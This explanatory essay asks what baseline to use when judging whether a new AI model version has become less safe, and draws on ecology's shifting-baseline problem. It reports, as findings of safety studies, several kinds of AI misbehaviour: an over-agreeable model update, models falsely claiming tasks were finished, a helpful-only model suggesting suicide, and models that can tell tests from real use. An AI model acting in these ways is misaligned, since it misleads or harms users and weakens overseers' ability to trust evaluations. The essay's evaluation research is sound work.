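# Shifting baselines: what to compare a new AI model version with when judging whether safety has declined

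## Why a verdict of "less safe" needs a point of comparison

A shifting baseline is a point of comparison that moves over time, so that people judging a gradual change lose sight of how far it has gone. The term comes from ecology, but a similar question arises with the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which their developers update many times after release. Whether a new version is less safe depends on the baseline, meaning the measurement or version it is compared with. The baseline could be the version it replaces, a much older version, an absolute limit on harm, a competitor's model, or the world before such systems existed. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, found that developers are inconsistent in specifying the baseline they use to estimate how much risk a new model adds.

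### The parts of a deployed system

A large language model generates text using a very large set of numbers called weights, which it learns in training. A version is a specific release of a model, with fixed weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a developer collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. In this cycle, conversations with users do not change the weights between releases, so a test result stays valid until the next update.

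The weights are only one part of what people use. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the other parts that typically sit behind a public model name: system prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), a retrieval component that fetches documents, classifiers that screen for misuse, settings that govern how the model picks its words, and the hardware and software that run it all. Providers change these on their own schedules, often without changing the name. A deployed system is a model version together with its instructions, filters, tools and users.

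The difference matters for safety because the same weights can be used in quite different systems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on tests of the two, Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted users. Instructions alone can also make a difference. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

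An update can change any of these parts. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists changes to weights, policy prompts and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a model for a particular job. In some of its examples, a change affects more than anyone intended. A developer may train a model on one narrow task and find that it now refuses, or fails to refuse, unrelated requests. Engineers may merge two adapters that testers had approved separately, and the combination may no longer satisfy the assumptions behind either approval.

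Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, conclude that evaluators should judge the whole arrangement, including the rules for when the system looks something up, passes a request to a stronger model or calls in a person, because some errors matter more than others. A badly rewritten meeting note wastes a minute of a user's time, whereas an unauthorised action on a customer's account may be impossible to undo, and a single accuracy score for the model averages the two. This is a good argument for testing the deployed system to learn what users face, but a weaker one for giving up tests of the model alone. A developer who wants to know whether new weights caused a decline has to change the weights while keeping the prompts, filters and tools the same.

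### How testers put a number on safety

A safety measure consists of a set of test prompts or tasks, a grader that decides whether each response breaks a rule, and a rate, usually the percentage of responses that do. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes such a measure for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own over many steps. It uses 40 scenarios and a panel of four judges. It compares generations by running older and newer models from the same product families through the same scenarios with the same panel, so that only the model differs between results.

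A low violation rate on its own is easy to achieve, since a model that refuses every request commits no violations. Anthropic therefore also tested how often Mythos 5.1 refused harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

Seemingly minor scoring choices also affect the result. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models on five benchmarks (standard test sets), using the same 200 questions per benchmark each time and three wordings of the prompt. The average change in score from one generation to the next was 8.0 percentage points, up or down, when they left out answers that the scoring program could not read, and 8.9 when they counted those answers as wrong. They advise readers to treat a score as belonging to the exact version tested and to measure again after each substantial release. That advice does not depend on these figures,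 which are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems because the models tested were small and most of the benchmarks were in non-standard form.

### Safety regression as a relation

A new model version has regressed on safety if its violation rate on a stated safety measure is higher than that of a baseline version. Someone who says only that the new version "is less safe" leaves the listener to guess both the baseline and the measure.

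To see why the baseline must be stated, suppose a developer releases three versions of a model in succession and runs the same test on each.

| Version (invented figures) | Violation rate | Change from the version before | Change from version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2% | – | – |
| Version 2 | 3% | +1 point | +1 point |
| Version 3 | 2.5% | −0.5 points | +0.5 points |

Version 3 of a model can be safer than version 2 but less safe than version 1. More testing can't determine which comparison is right, because one shows whether the latest update improved safety and the other shows whether the model has recovered from an earlier decline. A developer who reports only the change from the previous version will announce an improvement, even though the model is still less safe than version 1.

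Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression compared with Claude Opus 5 and an improvement over Mythos 5 on an automated test of overall misaligned behaviour. The same result would therefore look like a slight decline to a customer moving from Opus 5 and an improvement to one moving from Mythos 5.

The choice of measure can reverse a verdict as easily as the choice of baseline. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5, but it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim that it had finished a task. An average can also hide failures that are new to a version. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined updates within model families on six benchmarks and found that a new version can have higher average accuracy and still get some items wrong that the old one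 got right. The study measured accuracy, but the same can happen with safety violations. In the invented test of 1,000 prompts, version 2 commits 30 violations and version 3 commits 25. Those 25 could all be on prompts where version 2 also failed, or they could include 15 on prompts that version 2 handled safely. A user whose work depends on those 15 prompts would have reason to call version 3 less safe.

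Chance can also produce a difference between versions. With n prompts per version and violation rates p and q, the standard error of the difference (its typical size from luck alone) is roughly the square root of [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/n, if the two sets of results are independent. For versions 1 and 3, with 1,000 prompts each, the standard error is about 0.66 percentage points. This is larger than the half-point gap between them, so a tester could not say which was safer. With 10,000 prompts each, the standard error falls to about 0.21 points, and the gap becomes harder to attribute to chance.

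### Three things that "degradation" can mean

Users and journalists speak of a model "degrading" in at least three situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

The simplest explanation for a verdict of "less safe" is that the version got worse. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o, the model behind it, had become unusually agreeable. Ristea and Mavroudis recount that its developer, OpenAI, traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The name "GPT-4o" did not change, so researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

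A provider can also serve the same version differently. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation but came from three separate faults in the infrastructure that ran the models. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's incident notice, recorded fixes for all three by 12 September. The faults affected general quality and nobody presented them as a safety failure, but a fault of this type could also disable a filter. The provider would then need to repair the service, because retraining the model would not help.

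Outsiders cannot easily see how often the system running a model changes. OpenAI has attached a code to some responses, the "system fingerprint", which it says identifies the configuration that produced the response. Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same request repeatedly to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and collected 69,600 of these codes. Even the steadiest name, a dated release that OpenAI presents as fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common one accounted for under a fifth of the responses. OpenAI has not published exactly what makes the code change, so the finding is evidence that configurations varied but does not show whether the model's behaviour varied with them.

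Finally, the world around an unchanged version can become more dangerous. Criminals may learn new ways to get past a filter, or a company may connect an old model to its payment system. The old test score can then be accurate but misleading. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for monitoring certified systems, treats this as a failure of the baseline, in which the system drifts from its certified behaviour because its surroundings no longer resemble those in which certifiers tested it. The proposal prescribes a new certification, or a revision of the conditions under which the system may operate, when the surroundings have changed, and reserves restrictions and suspension for systems that have themselves changed.

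Ideas of what counts as safe also change. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), an interview study with people who build safety benchmarks, one participant said that communities expect different things of a model depending on how much they have used it. Participants knew that such shifts could make a benchmark less valid, but only one reported updating a benchmark regularly in response.

People can complain of decline even when the version, the service and its surroundings have not changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It included only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. On average, 17.1% of votes declared both answers bad, but for the same pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and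 August 2024. Individual voters grew harsher over time. Yet in 2024, among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start.

A shift toward harder questions does not seem to explain the rise. The rise barely shrank when the researchers controlled for language, topic and difficulty, and it persisted on easy prompts, although they could not check the questions directly because the data contain no prompt text. Their voters judged whether answers were acceptable, which is broader than safety. Still, if human graders scored the old version in 2023 and others score the new one today, some of the difference in safety scores may come from the graders. Having the same people judge both versions in the same period avoids this problem.

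### The question from ecology

Ecologists have long faced a similar problem. They interpret measurements of an ecosystem by comparing them with a reference condition, usually its state with little or no human disturbance. *Translating Ecological Integrity terms into operational language to inform societies* (2018) points out that this reference may be wrong, because people can mistake an already degraded ecosystem for a natural one. When this error recurs from one generation to the next, it is called shifting baseline syndrome.

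AI developers may make the same error with successive models, but this is a conjecture to test, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Chatbot Arena voters became stricter as models improved, the reverse of what ecologists fear. The closest parallel in writing about AI comes from the study of industrial accidents. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that every generation of AI systems released without catastrophe expands the "implicit safety baseline" for the next, much as NASA came to accept damage to the seals of its space shuttles because flight after flight returned safely, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. They chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, and they say the cases show how such drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They did not measure whether standards at AI companies have slipped.

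Unlike an ecologist, who cannot go back and survey the reef of 1900 again, a developer can store the weights of an old model and run it next year on the same prompts as its successor. It is still unclear whether any earlier state of an AI model should serve as the baseline, as the undisturbed reef does in ecology, and how much of the ecologists' problem goes away when old versions can be retested.

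## What ecologists mean by a reference condition

### Pauly's warning to fisheries scientists

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline syndrome in 1995, in a one-page essay about his own profession. He argued that fisheries scientists tend to take the stock sizes they saw at the start of their careers as the baseline and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and that generation takes the smaller stocks as its baseline.

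Suppose a fish stock of 100,000 tonnes falls by 40% during each of three successive careers, to 60,000 tonnes, then 36,000, then 21,600. Each generation measures from the start of its own career and correctly reports a 40% loss, but the stock has fallen by 78% in total.

Pauly worried that scientists who start from a depleted stock will underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low. He wanted his colleagues to treat old anecdotes as data. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather who, while fishing for mackerel in the strait between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s, was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that kept getting tangled in his nets.

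### Do people's baselines really shift?

The essay contained no measurements of anyone's baseline. Researchers later looked for the effect by surveying 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about 60 years. They asked which species and fishing sites had become depleted, and old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, on their best day as young fishers had on theirs.

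People remember the grouper figure, but it is better evidence of what happened to the fish than of how anyone perceived them. Older fishers have also had more days at sea, and so more chances of a record catch, though that can hardly explain a 25-fold gap. Better evidence for Pauly's idea is that few of the young fishers realised large species had ever been common, although people still alive could remember when they were.

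Fishers elsewhere show the same pattern. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that at Arraial do Cabo in Brazil, 73% of older beach-net fishermen said that people had overfished one species of shark, while beginners thought the shark was naturally rare there. Fish that earlier crews ignored or used as bait had become the main targets. A newcomer sees boats landing fish and has no obvious reason to suspect that anything is missing. In the northern Gulf of California, *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* found that older fishers tended to perceive a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did.

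Old people may be nostalgic, so a disagreement between them and the young is not enough to establish shifting baseline syndrome. Sarah Papworth and colleagues wrote in 2009 that the evidence must also show that the environment has changed and that the changes people perceive agree with the biological data. If perceptions differ with age or experience, the cause may be "generational amnesia", in which the young never learn what the old knew. They also described "personal amnesia", in which people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now.

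These conditions are hard to meet because they require biological records from the same years as people's memories. Papworth's team used birds in an English village. Imperial College London's announcement of the study, *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), cautioned that time can distort both individual and collective memory, and that nothing can replace long-term independent monitoring. This sensibly qualifies Pauly's case for anecdotes, since the grandfather's story proves that tuna were there but can't be used to work out how many.

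In a larger test, *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) used online questionnaires to ask the British public about long-term change in ten bird species. It found generational amnesia, and a few participants also showed personal amnesia, judging the birds' present abundance well but remembering no change. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) reported that, for the house sparrow and the tree pipit, two of the most threatened birds in the survey, older people were more likely to know how the species was declining and to support action to conserve it.

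Professionals may be less prone to the error than Pauly feared. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* questioned 44 people who manage or monitor birds and found that experience had no significant effect on what they took to be a species' current, maximum or target abundance. The sample was small, but a further calculation suggested that any effect a larger sample might detect would be too slight to matter in practice. Perhaps people who work with survey data every day rely less on memory, though the study did not test this.

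A systematic review, *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found the pattern in many places, but its strength varied widely. In one Alaskan case, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones, while other cases showed almost no difference. The review could not calculate an overall effect size because too few studies reported comparable data. It also warned of "memory illusion", in which people recall a change that never took place. Together, the studies make a good case that baselines can shift within a lifetime, especially among people who have only their own experience to go on, but not that they always do.

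### Five things the term can mean

Calling a baseline "shifted" assumes that there is a proper baseline it has shifted from. Ecologists who assess rivers and lakes have had to define that baseline because the water laws of both the United States and the European Union include the idea of a reference condition. By 2006 they were using the phrase in so many ways that a group of stream ecologists proposed reserving "reference condition" for the natural state and giving each substitute for that state its own name.

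| Term | State it refers to | Usual way of estimating it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference condition for biological integrity | Natural plant and animal life, without significant human disturbance | Approximated through one of the states below |
| Minimally disturbed condition | Places that people have barely affected | Surveys of near-natural sites |
| Historical condition | The state at a chosen time in the past | Old records, sediments, statistical models |
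| Least disturbed condition | The best places left in today's landscape | Surveys of the best remaining sites |
| Best attainable condition | What the best remaining places could become under good management | Models and expert judgement |

The choice among these reference conditions can decide whether a stream passes. For example, biologists might score a region's streams from 0 to 100 on the health of their insect life, and count a stream as impaired if it falls more than 10 points short of the reference. Near-natural streams in remote hills might score about 85, and the best streams left in the farmed lowlands about 55. A lowland stream that scores 50 would pass if the reference were the least disturbed condition, represented by the best lowland streams, but fail if it were the minimally disturbed condition, represented by the hill streams. The hill streams can serve as a reference only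 if they are similar enough to the lowland stream.

The least disturbed condition also changes over time. If farming intensifies across the whole lowland and the best streams drop to 45, the stream that scored 50 is now better than its reference without having improved. This is the problem Pauly described, but here it comes from the definition rather than from people's memories. The minimally disturbed condition is steadier because it refers to a near-absence of human influence, however few such places remain, but in many regions there are none left to use as a reference.

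The best attainable condition lies between the two. It is the condition that the best remaining sites would reach after years of the best management people could realistically apply. It is useful for setting goals, but it depends on a judgement about what is realistic.

### Estimating a state that nobody surveyed

Ecologists usually compare a stream with reference sites, which are streams of similar size, slope and geology that people have disturbed much less. They typically sample between 10 and 100 of these sites, because any single one might be unusual. The spread among the sites indicates how much streams differ naturally.

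One widely used family of models uses such sites to predict which animals should turn up in each new stream. The models group reference sites that have similar animals, then use a stream's natural features to estimate how likely it is to belong to each group, and from that how likely each kind of animal is to appear in a sample. The sum of those probabilities is the number of kinds ecologists should expect to find. If they expect 20 kinds and find 12, the ratio of observed to expected is 0.6, and the missing eight suggest that something is wrong. How serious the shortfall is depends on how much the ratio varies among the reference sites.

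Where good reference sites are scarce, ecologists may rely on the judgement of biologists who know the region. This is quick and can draw on knowledge that isn't in any database. But these biologists learned what a healthy stream looks like from the streams they happened to see, so the method is open to the error that Pauly described.

Another approach is to take all the streams in a region as they are now, good and bad, and set the standard at some point in the distribution, such as the score that the top quarter reach. Analysts then don't have to decide which sites count as undisturbed. But with that cutoff, a quarter of the streams are guaranteed to meet the standard, even if all of them are badly polluted.

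Lakes offer better evidence of their past because they keep physical records. Mud settles on the bottom each year and buries the shells of diatoms, which are microscopic algae. Different species thrive at different levels of phosphorus, the nutrient in fertiliser and sewage that feeds algal blooms. Ecologists first study many present-day lakes to learn which species live at which phosphorus levels. Then they drill out a column of sediment, identify the diatoms at the bottom and the top, and use them to estimate phosphorus levels before the disturbance and now. If the difference is larger than the method's typical error, the lake has changed. The method assumes that each species thrived at the same phosphorus levels in the past as it does today. Ecologists have used it mainly for lakes and other still waters, and much less for rivers.

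### Hindcasting the streams of Lake Ontario

Hindcasting estimates a reference condition for places that have neither clean reference sites nor a physical record. Kilgour and Stanfield (2006), in *Hindcasting Reference Conditions in Streams*, applied it to the Canadian streams that flow into Lake Ontario. Six to seven million people live in the region, and settlers and their descendants have been developing it for more than 200 years, so too few undisturbed streams remain to serve as reference sites. But hundreds of streams there are disturbed to varying degrees, and the method uses the differences among them to estimate what each one would be like undisturbed.

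Kilgour and Stanfield measured human influence by impervious cover, the share of land covered by surfaces that rain cannot soak into, such as roofs and roads. They rated forest 1, pasture 5, intensive farming 10 and towns 20. A stream's rating depends on the mix of land in its catchment, the area that drains into it. They fitted equations relating each stream's fish, bottom-dwelling animals, water temperature and width to this rating and to natural features such as catchment size. To hindcast, they kept a stream's natural features as they are and set the rating to 1, as if forest covered the whole catchment.

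Their worked example is a site on Wilmot Creek, and the quantity is the weight of fish per 100 square metres of stream, on a logarithmic scale. The equation starts from a constant of −3.84. The size of the catchment adds 13.86, and a correction for very large catchments takes away 6.85. Groundwater flow makes almost no difference (−0.005), and the forest rating of 1 takes away another 0.066:

−3.84 + 13.86 − 6.85 − 0.005 − 0.066 ≈ 3.10

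The surveyors measured 2.34 at the site, 0.76 below the model's estimate for a forested catchment. Converted from logarithms to weights, the estimate is about 1,260 grams of fish, and the stream held about 220, roughly a sixth as much.

Whether that counts as damage depends on how much streams differ for reasons the equation leaves out. The standard deviation, or typical scatter around the equation, is 0.46 on the same scale, so Wilmot Creek's gap of 0.76 puts it 1.64 standard deviations below its estimated reference. Kilgour and Stanfield called a site "likely impaired" on a measure if it was between two and three standard deviations worse than the reference, and "impaired" beyond three. Wilmot Creek therefore counts as unimpaired on fish weight, even though it has apparently lost five-sixths of its fish.

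The equation makes this outcome almost inevitable. Each extra point of impervious cover lowers the logarithm of fish weight by 0.066. If intensive farming replaced forest across an entire catchment, the impervious-cover rating would rise by nine points, and a stream that followed the equation exactly would lose about three-quarters of its fish by weight. It would still pass, because it would be only 1.3 standard deviations below the reference. The result is similar for temperature. The streams averaged 21°C in summer heat, compared with a hindcast of 17°C. That rise is large enough to affect trout and salmon substantially, but it is only slightly more than one standard deviation.

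"Unimpaired" in this scheme therefore means that any damage does not stand out from the scatter. Kilgour and Stanfield warn that a site within the normal range may still have suffered large or important effects. A more sensitive measure, a score for the mix of fish species, put most sites more than two standard deviations from their hindcast state, because fish that tolerate warm water had replaced those that need cold. But most sites had more species than the hindcast, with an average of six against four. A reference condition can have fewer species than the present, and a rule that counts extra species as an improvement would rate some of these streams as better because they had warmed.

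Hindcasting also has a limit that more data from present streams cannot remove. Atlantic salmon once lived in these waters but disappeared after settlers cleared the forests. The cold-water fish in the survey included Chinook and coho salmon and rainbow trout, which people brought from the Pacific side of the continent, and brown trout, which came from Europe. A "cold-water" reference calculated from the equations, made up mainly of salmon, trout and sculpins, is therefore a community of today's fish in a forested landscape. No such community existed there before settlement. Hindcasting gives a useful estimate of the effect of the land use, but it does not recover the past.

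### Why the original state is often out of reach

Nobody has been able to check the Lake Ontario hindcasts, because no one counted the fish before European settlers arrived. Such gaps are common, since people usually start monitoring a resource once they depend on it or worry about it, and by then they have often changed it.

Written history fills part of the gap, but it is biased toward extremes because chroniclers note floods and pass over ordinary years. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compared centuries of written accounts of climate extremes with natural records of the same events. How far the writers overstated or understated an extreme was related to the similar events that had come before it. An archive can therefore contain the shifted baselines of the people who wrote it. It is also weakest on normal conditions,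 which are what a reference condition needs to describe.

Even with perfect records, ecologists could not identify a single original state. Lisle and colleagues point out that floods, volcanic eruptions and wildfires disturb ecosystems without human help, so every system is at some stage of change following a major event. If a river's trout population naturally varies between 200 and 900, comparing it with a single survey from a good year would make an ordinary count of 300 look like a collapse. Lisle and colleagues therefore want any use of reference conditions to include an analysis of how much conditions vary over time and from place to place. Ecologists call the range over time the historic range of variability, and a site is a cause for concern when it leaves that range.

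A range is fairer than a snapshot, but somebody still has to choose the period it covers. A longer period includes more extremes, so a damaged site is more likely to fall within the range. A range for the Lake Ontario basin that went back 20,000 years would be absurd, because the basin was under ice then. North American ecologists often choose the time just before European settlement. Indigenous peoples had by then been burning, hunting and farming there for thousands of years, so the date marks a change in the kind and scale of human influence, not its beginning. Much of Europe has no comparable date, because farmers cleared the land millennia ago. Ecologists can use evidence to work out what a place was like in 1750 or 1850, sometimes in detail, but not to determine which year should be the standard.

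### How much authority the past should have

Some ecologists think these difficulties are a reason to work harder on history. Their best argument comes from cases where planners left it out, such as the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea that is now a protected area. In 2012 the Joint Nature Conservation Committee, which advises the British government, based its restoration objectives for the bank on data from the previous ten years, although historical records show that the bank had changed enormously since the early nineteenth century. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* recounts that this choice ignored two centuries of loss and left the restoration of fish communities out of consideration. An imprecise historical baseline would have been far more useful than a precise recent one. The same work also relays the argument that present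 conditions are the result of historical processes and may be unstable, so managers who try to keep a place as it is now can create new threats.

Other ecologists reply that some places cannot be returned to their earlier state. Richard Hobbs and colleagues popularised the term "novel ecosystem" for a combination of species and conditions resulting from human activity that has no historical counterpart and persists without further management. In Puerto Rico, for instance, introduced African tulip trees spread over abandoned farmland and formed new forests, and native trees have since taken root beneath them.

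The case for accepting such places combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that they cannot return to their earlier state, because a species is extinct, the soil has gone or the climate has warmed. The other is that people should not try to restore them, because that would cost too much or destroy something valuable. Cutting down the tulip trees, for example, would remove the shade in which the native seedlings are growing.

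Carolina Murcia and colleagues criticized the concept in 2014, arguing that its supporters have no reliable way to tell when an ecosystem can no longer be restored, and that many supposed barriers are really shortages of money or political will. If so, the label could give governments and companies an excuse to abandon places that people could still repair. The Ontario landscape partly supports both sides. Forest has grown back on some of its old farmland, which an observer in 1900 might have considered beyond recovery. The original salmon population has not come back, and the young Atlantic salmon that biologists have stocked in the streams descend from populations elsewhere.

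Much of the quarrel comes from using one baseline both to measure how far a place has changed and to set a target for managers. The novel-ecosystem argument is strong against using the historical state as a target, at least where the obstacle to restoring it really is permanent, but much weaker against using it as a measure, since being unable to reverse a loss does not make it smaller. An agency could compare a stream with its estimated state before settlement to report the damage, and use the best attainable condition to decide what to do next. If it reported only progress towards the attainable target, a stream could reach 100% even if all its original salmon were gone.

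## Does an AI model have an undisturbed original state?

Anyone judging AI models against a reference condition must first decide which state of a model corresponds to an undisturbed stream. The argument that such a state exists needs four premises. These premises are a reconstruction and shouldn't be attributed to any single author.

1. The model was once in a state that nobody had disturbed.
2. That state was good, or at least has authority as a standard.
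3. Later versions are later states of the same thing.
4. The further a version departs from the original state, the greater the harm.

If all four were true, a developer could measure the difference between the original and today's version and report it as lost safety. Ecologists judging a stream can make a fair case for all four, despite the difficulties over dates and natural variation. For an AI model, the plausible candidates for the original state are the model before safety training, the first version released to the public, and the last version to pass a full safety assessment.

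### The model before safety training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. If safety training is the disturbance, the undisturbed state is the model just before that training began.

Some models never had an undisturbed original state. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tested safety measures introduced at different points in pretraining, including the start. A model trained with them from the start has no earlier state except the random numbers that training begins with. Starting early reduced general ability only slightly, and under ordinary settings it made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests, so developers have little reason to avoid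 it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements that begin with the choice of pretraining data, so at least one leading model has already been trained this way.

Developers who want to test a model without safety training often build one, called a "helpful-only" model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how researchers did this for GPT-4o. They removed safety-related questions and refusals from the post-training data, then trained the model to answer every query. The result is not an earlier version of the model that the public used, because the two went through different post-training. Its closest counterpart in ecology is the hindcast stream in Ontario, which Kilgour and Stanfield estimated by setting one human influence to its minimum. AI researchers, however, can run their reconstruction and test it.

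Even so, a helpful-only model may differ from the released one in more than its restraints. On a test of how mutations change the function of a human protein, OpenAI scored the ordinary Astra at 0.40 and a helpful-only version at 0.35. On a test of which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Gaps this small may be due to chance, but if safety training only held a model back, the helpful-only version should do at least as well on both tests.

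The claim that the original state was good is harder to defend. Anthropic tests whether a model can run a political influence campaign for several weeks on simulated social media platforms that ban accounts and limit posting much as real ones do. The helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored close to the maximum, while the fully trained version refused to take part. Here the departure from the original state made the model safer. Similarly, removing naturally occurring arsenic from spring water changes its natural condition without damaging it.

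A helpful-only model, which has had no safety training, is dangerous mainly because it will help anyone with almost anything. The helpful-only GPT-4o showed no general tendency to behave badly. It scored 7% on a measure of misalignment because of a few narrow failings, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Safety training also does not always make a difference. When researchers trained helpful-only and safety-trained models on data full of incorrect answers, both kinds became misaligned to a similar degree.

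### Results before and after mitigations

A baseline can be worth measuring even if it is a poor standard for how a model should behave. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposed that companies test their models both with and without mitigations (training, filters and other measures that reduce danger). It argued that either result can mislead on its own. A low score after mitigations may mean that the model cannot do something dangerous, or that it can but refuses. The difference matters if someone finds a way around the refusals.

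One of the tests in the GPT-6 Astra card has this problem. It has 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make biological threats, and the experts' consensus answers were right on 48 of them (80%). Astra got 38 right (63.33%) and 6 wrong, and it refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to the other 16. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%). Astra's real ability therefore lies somewhere between 38 and 54, a range that includes the experts' score. Testing a helpful-only version that answered all 60 questions would narrow that range.

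Adjusting for refusals can also distort comparisons between versions. If a new version refuses more questions than the old one, its adjusted score rises even without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI attributed some of Astra's apparent jumps in biology mostly to this effect.

In early 2025, companies seldom provided the evidence to settle such questions. The proposal's review of disclosures by leading developers found that they rarely tested models both before and after mitigations, lacked standardised methods, and often published reports too vague to inform policy. The proposal called for companies to disclose test results from both stages to approved government bodies. If no separate pre-mitigation model existed, the company would have to build a helpful-only one.

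Two of the largest developers have since published some test results for helpful-only versions of their models. OpenAI did so for several of Astra's biology tests, and gave SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. Anthropic published scores for helpful-only versions of four models on its influence campaign tests and said that the fully trained versions refused.

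| Model | Discouraging voters (helpful-only, out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (helpful-only, out of 32) | Fully trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | Refused |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 | Refused |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 | Refused |

The right-hand column shows no change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, but the other columns show that Mythos 5.1 is better at running influence campaigns, so its refusals now hold back more capability. How much more is unclear, because the scores are close to the test's maximum and Claude simulated the people whom the campaigns tried to influence.

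The same table shows why the untreated model cannot serve as a fixed reference, a point that Anthropic does not make. Every version has its own untreated counterpart, and the counterparts are becoming more capable. In an invented example, the helpful-only version of one model completes 40% of a set of harmful tasks and the released version completes 2%. For its successor, the figures are 80% and 4%. Mitigations lowered the completion rate by 38 percentage points in the old model and by 76 in the new one. A developer who measured safety by that reduction could report that its safeguards had become twice as effective, although the new released model completes twice as many harmful tasks as the old one.

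### The first release and the last approved version

The developer had already spent months shaping the model before its first public release, so that version was not an undisturbed original state. The developer may also have changed its mind since the release about what a safe answer is. The release date still matters somewhat, because the public could not misuse the model before then.

OpenAI changed its refusal policy between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company's models used to refuse any request that too closely resembled asking for advice on wrongdoing. They consider that policy appropriate for the original GPT-4 of 2023. The newer policy permits an answer unless it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. That overview departs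 from the first release's behaviour but doesn't violate the current policy.

Anyone who uses the first release as the reference therefore has to say whether they mean its behaviour or the rules its developer applied to it. A developer that relaxed its rules every year could report a falling violation rate for a model that never improved. There is some evidence that this did not happen with GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues had outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compare the reasoning version of GPT-5 with an earlier model, o3, on requests about illicit behaviour. The reviewers judged 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

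The last version to pass a full assessment is a more defensible baseline, because someone examined it and accepted its risks. But that approval relied on the evidence available at the time, and new evidence can weaken the case for it even if the model hasn't changed. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

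Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though this had so far had only a modest effect on its behaviour. If that effect grows, passing a test will be weaker evidence of how the approved version treated its users.

### Are successive versions the same thing?

When ecologists say a stream has declined, they are comparing it with its own earlier state, in the same valley with the same rainfall. A new AI model may share little with the old one except a brand name. According to Yuan and colleagues, o3 and GPT-5 differ in architecture, training data and overall capability. To isolate the effect of the new safety training method, the researchers trained a separate pair of models that differed only in that method.

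The same model name can cover more than one version. OpenAI warns that the figures it lists for earlier models next to Astra's may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

An original state would be even harder to identify in systems that keep learning while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative distinguishes these systems, whose weights change in response to users, from chatbots that only look up notes on past conversations. An engineer can delete a harmful document that a chatbot retrieves, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. A continually learning system also has no fixed versions to compare unless somebody saves copies as it changes.

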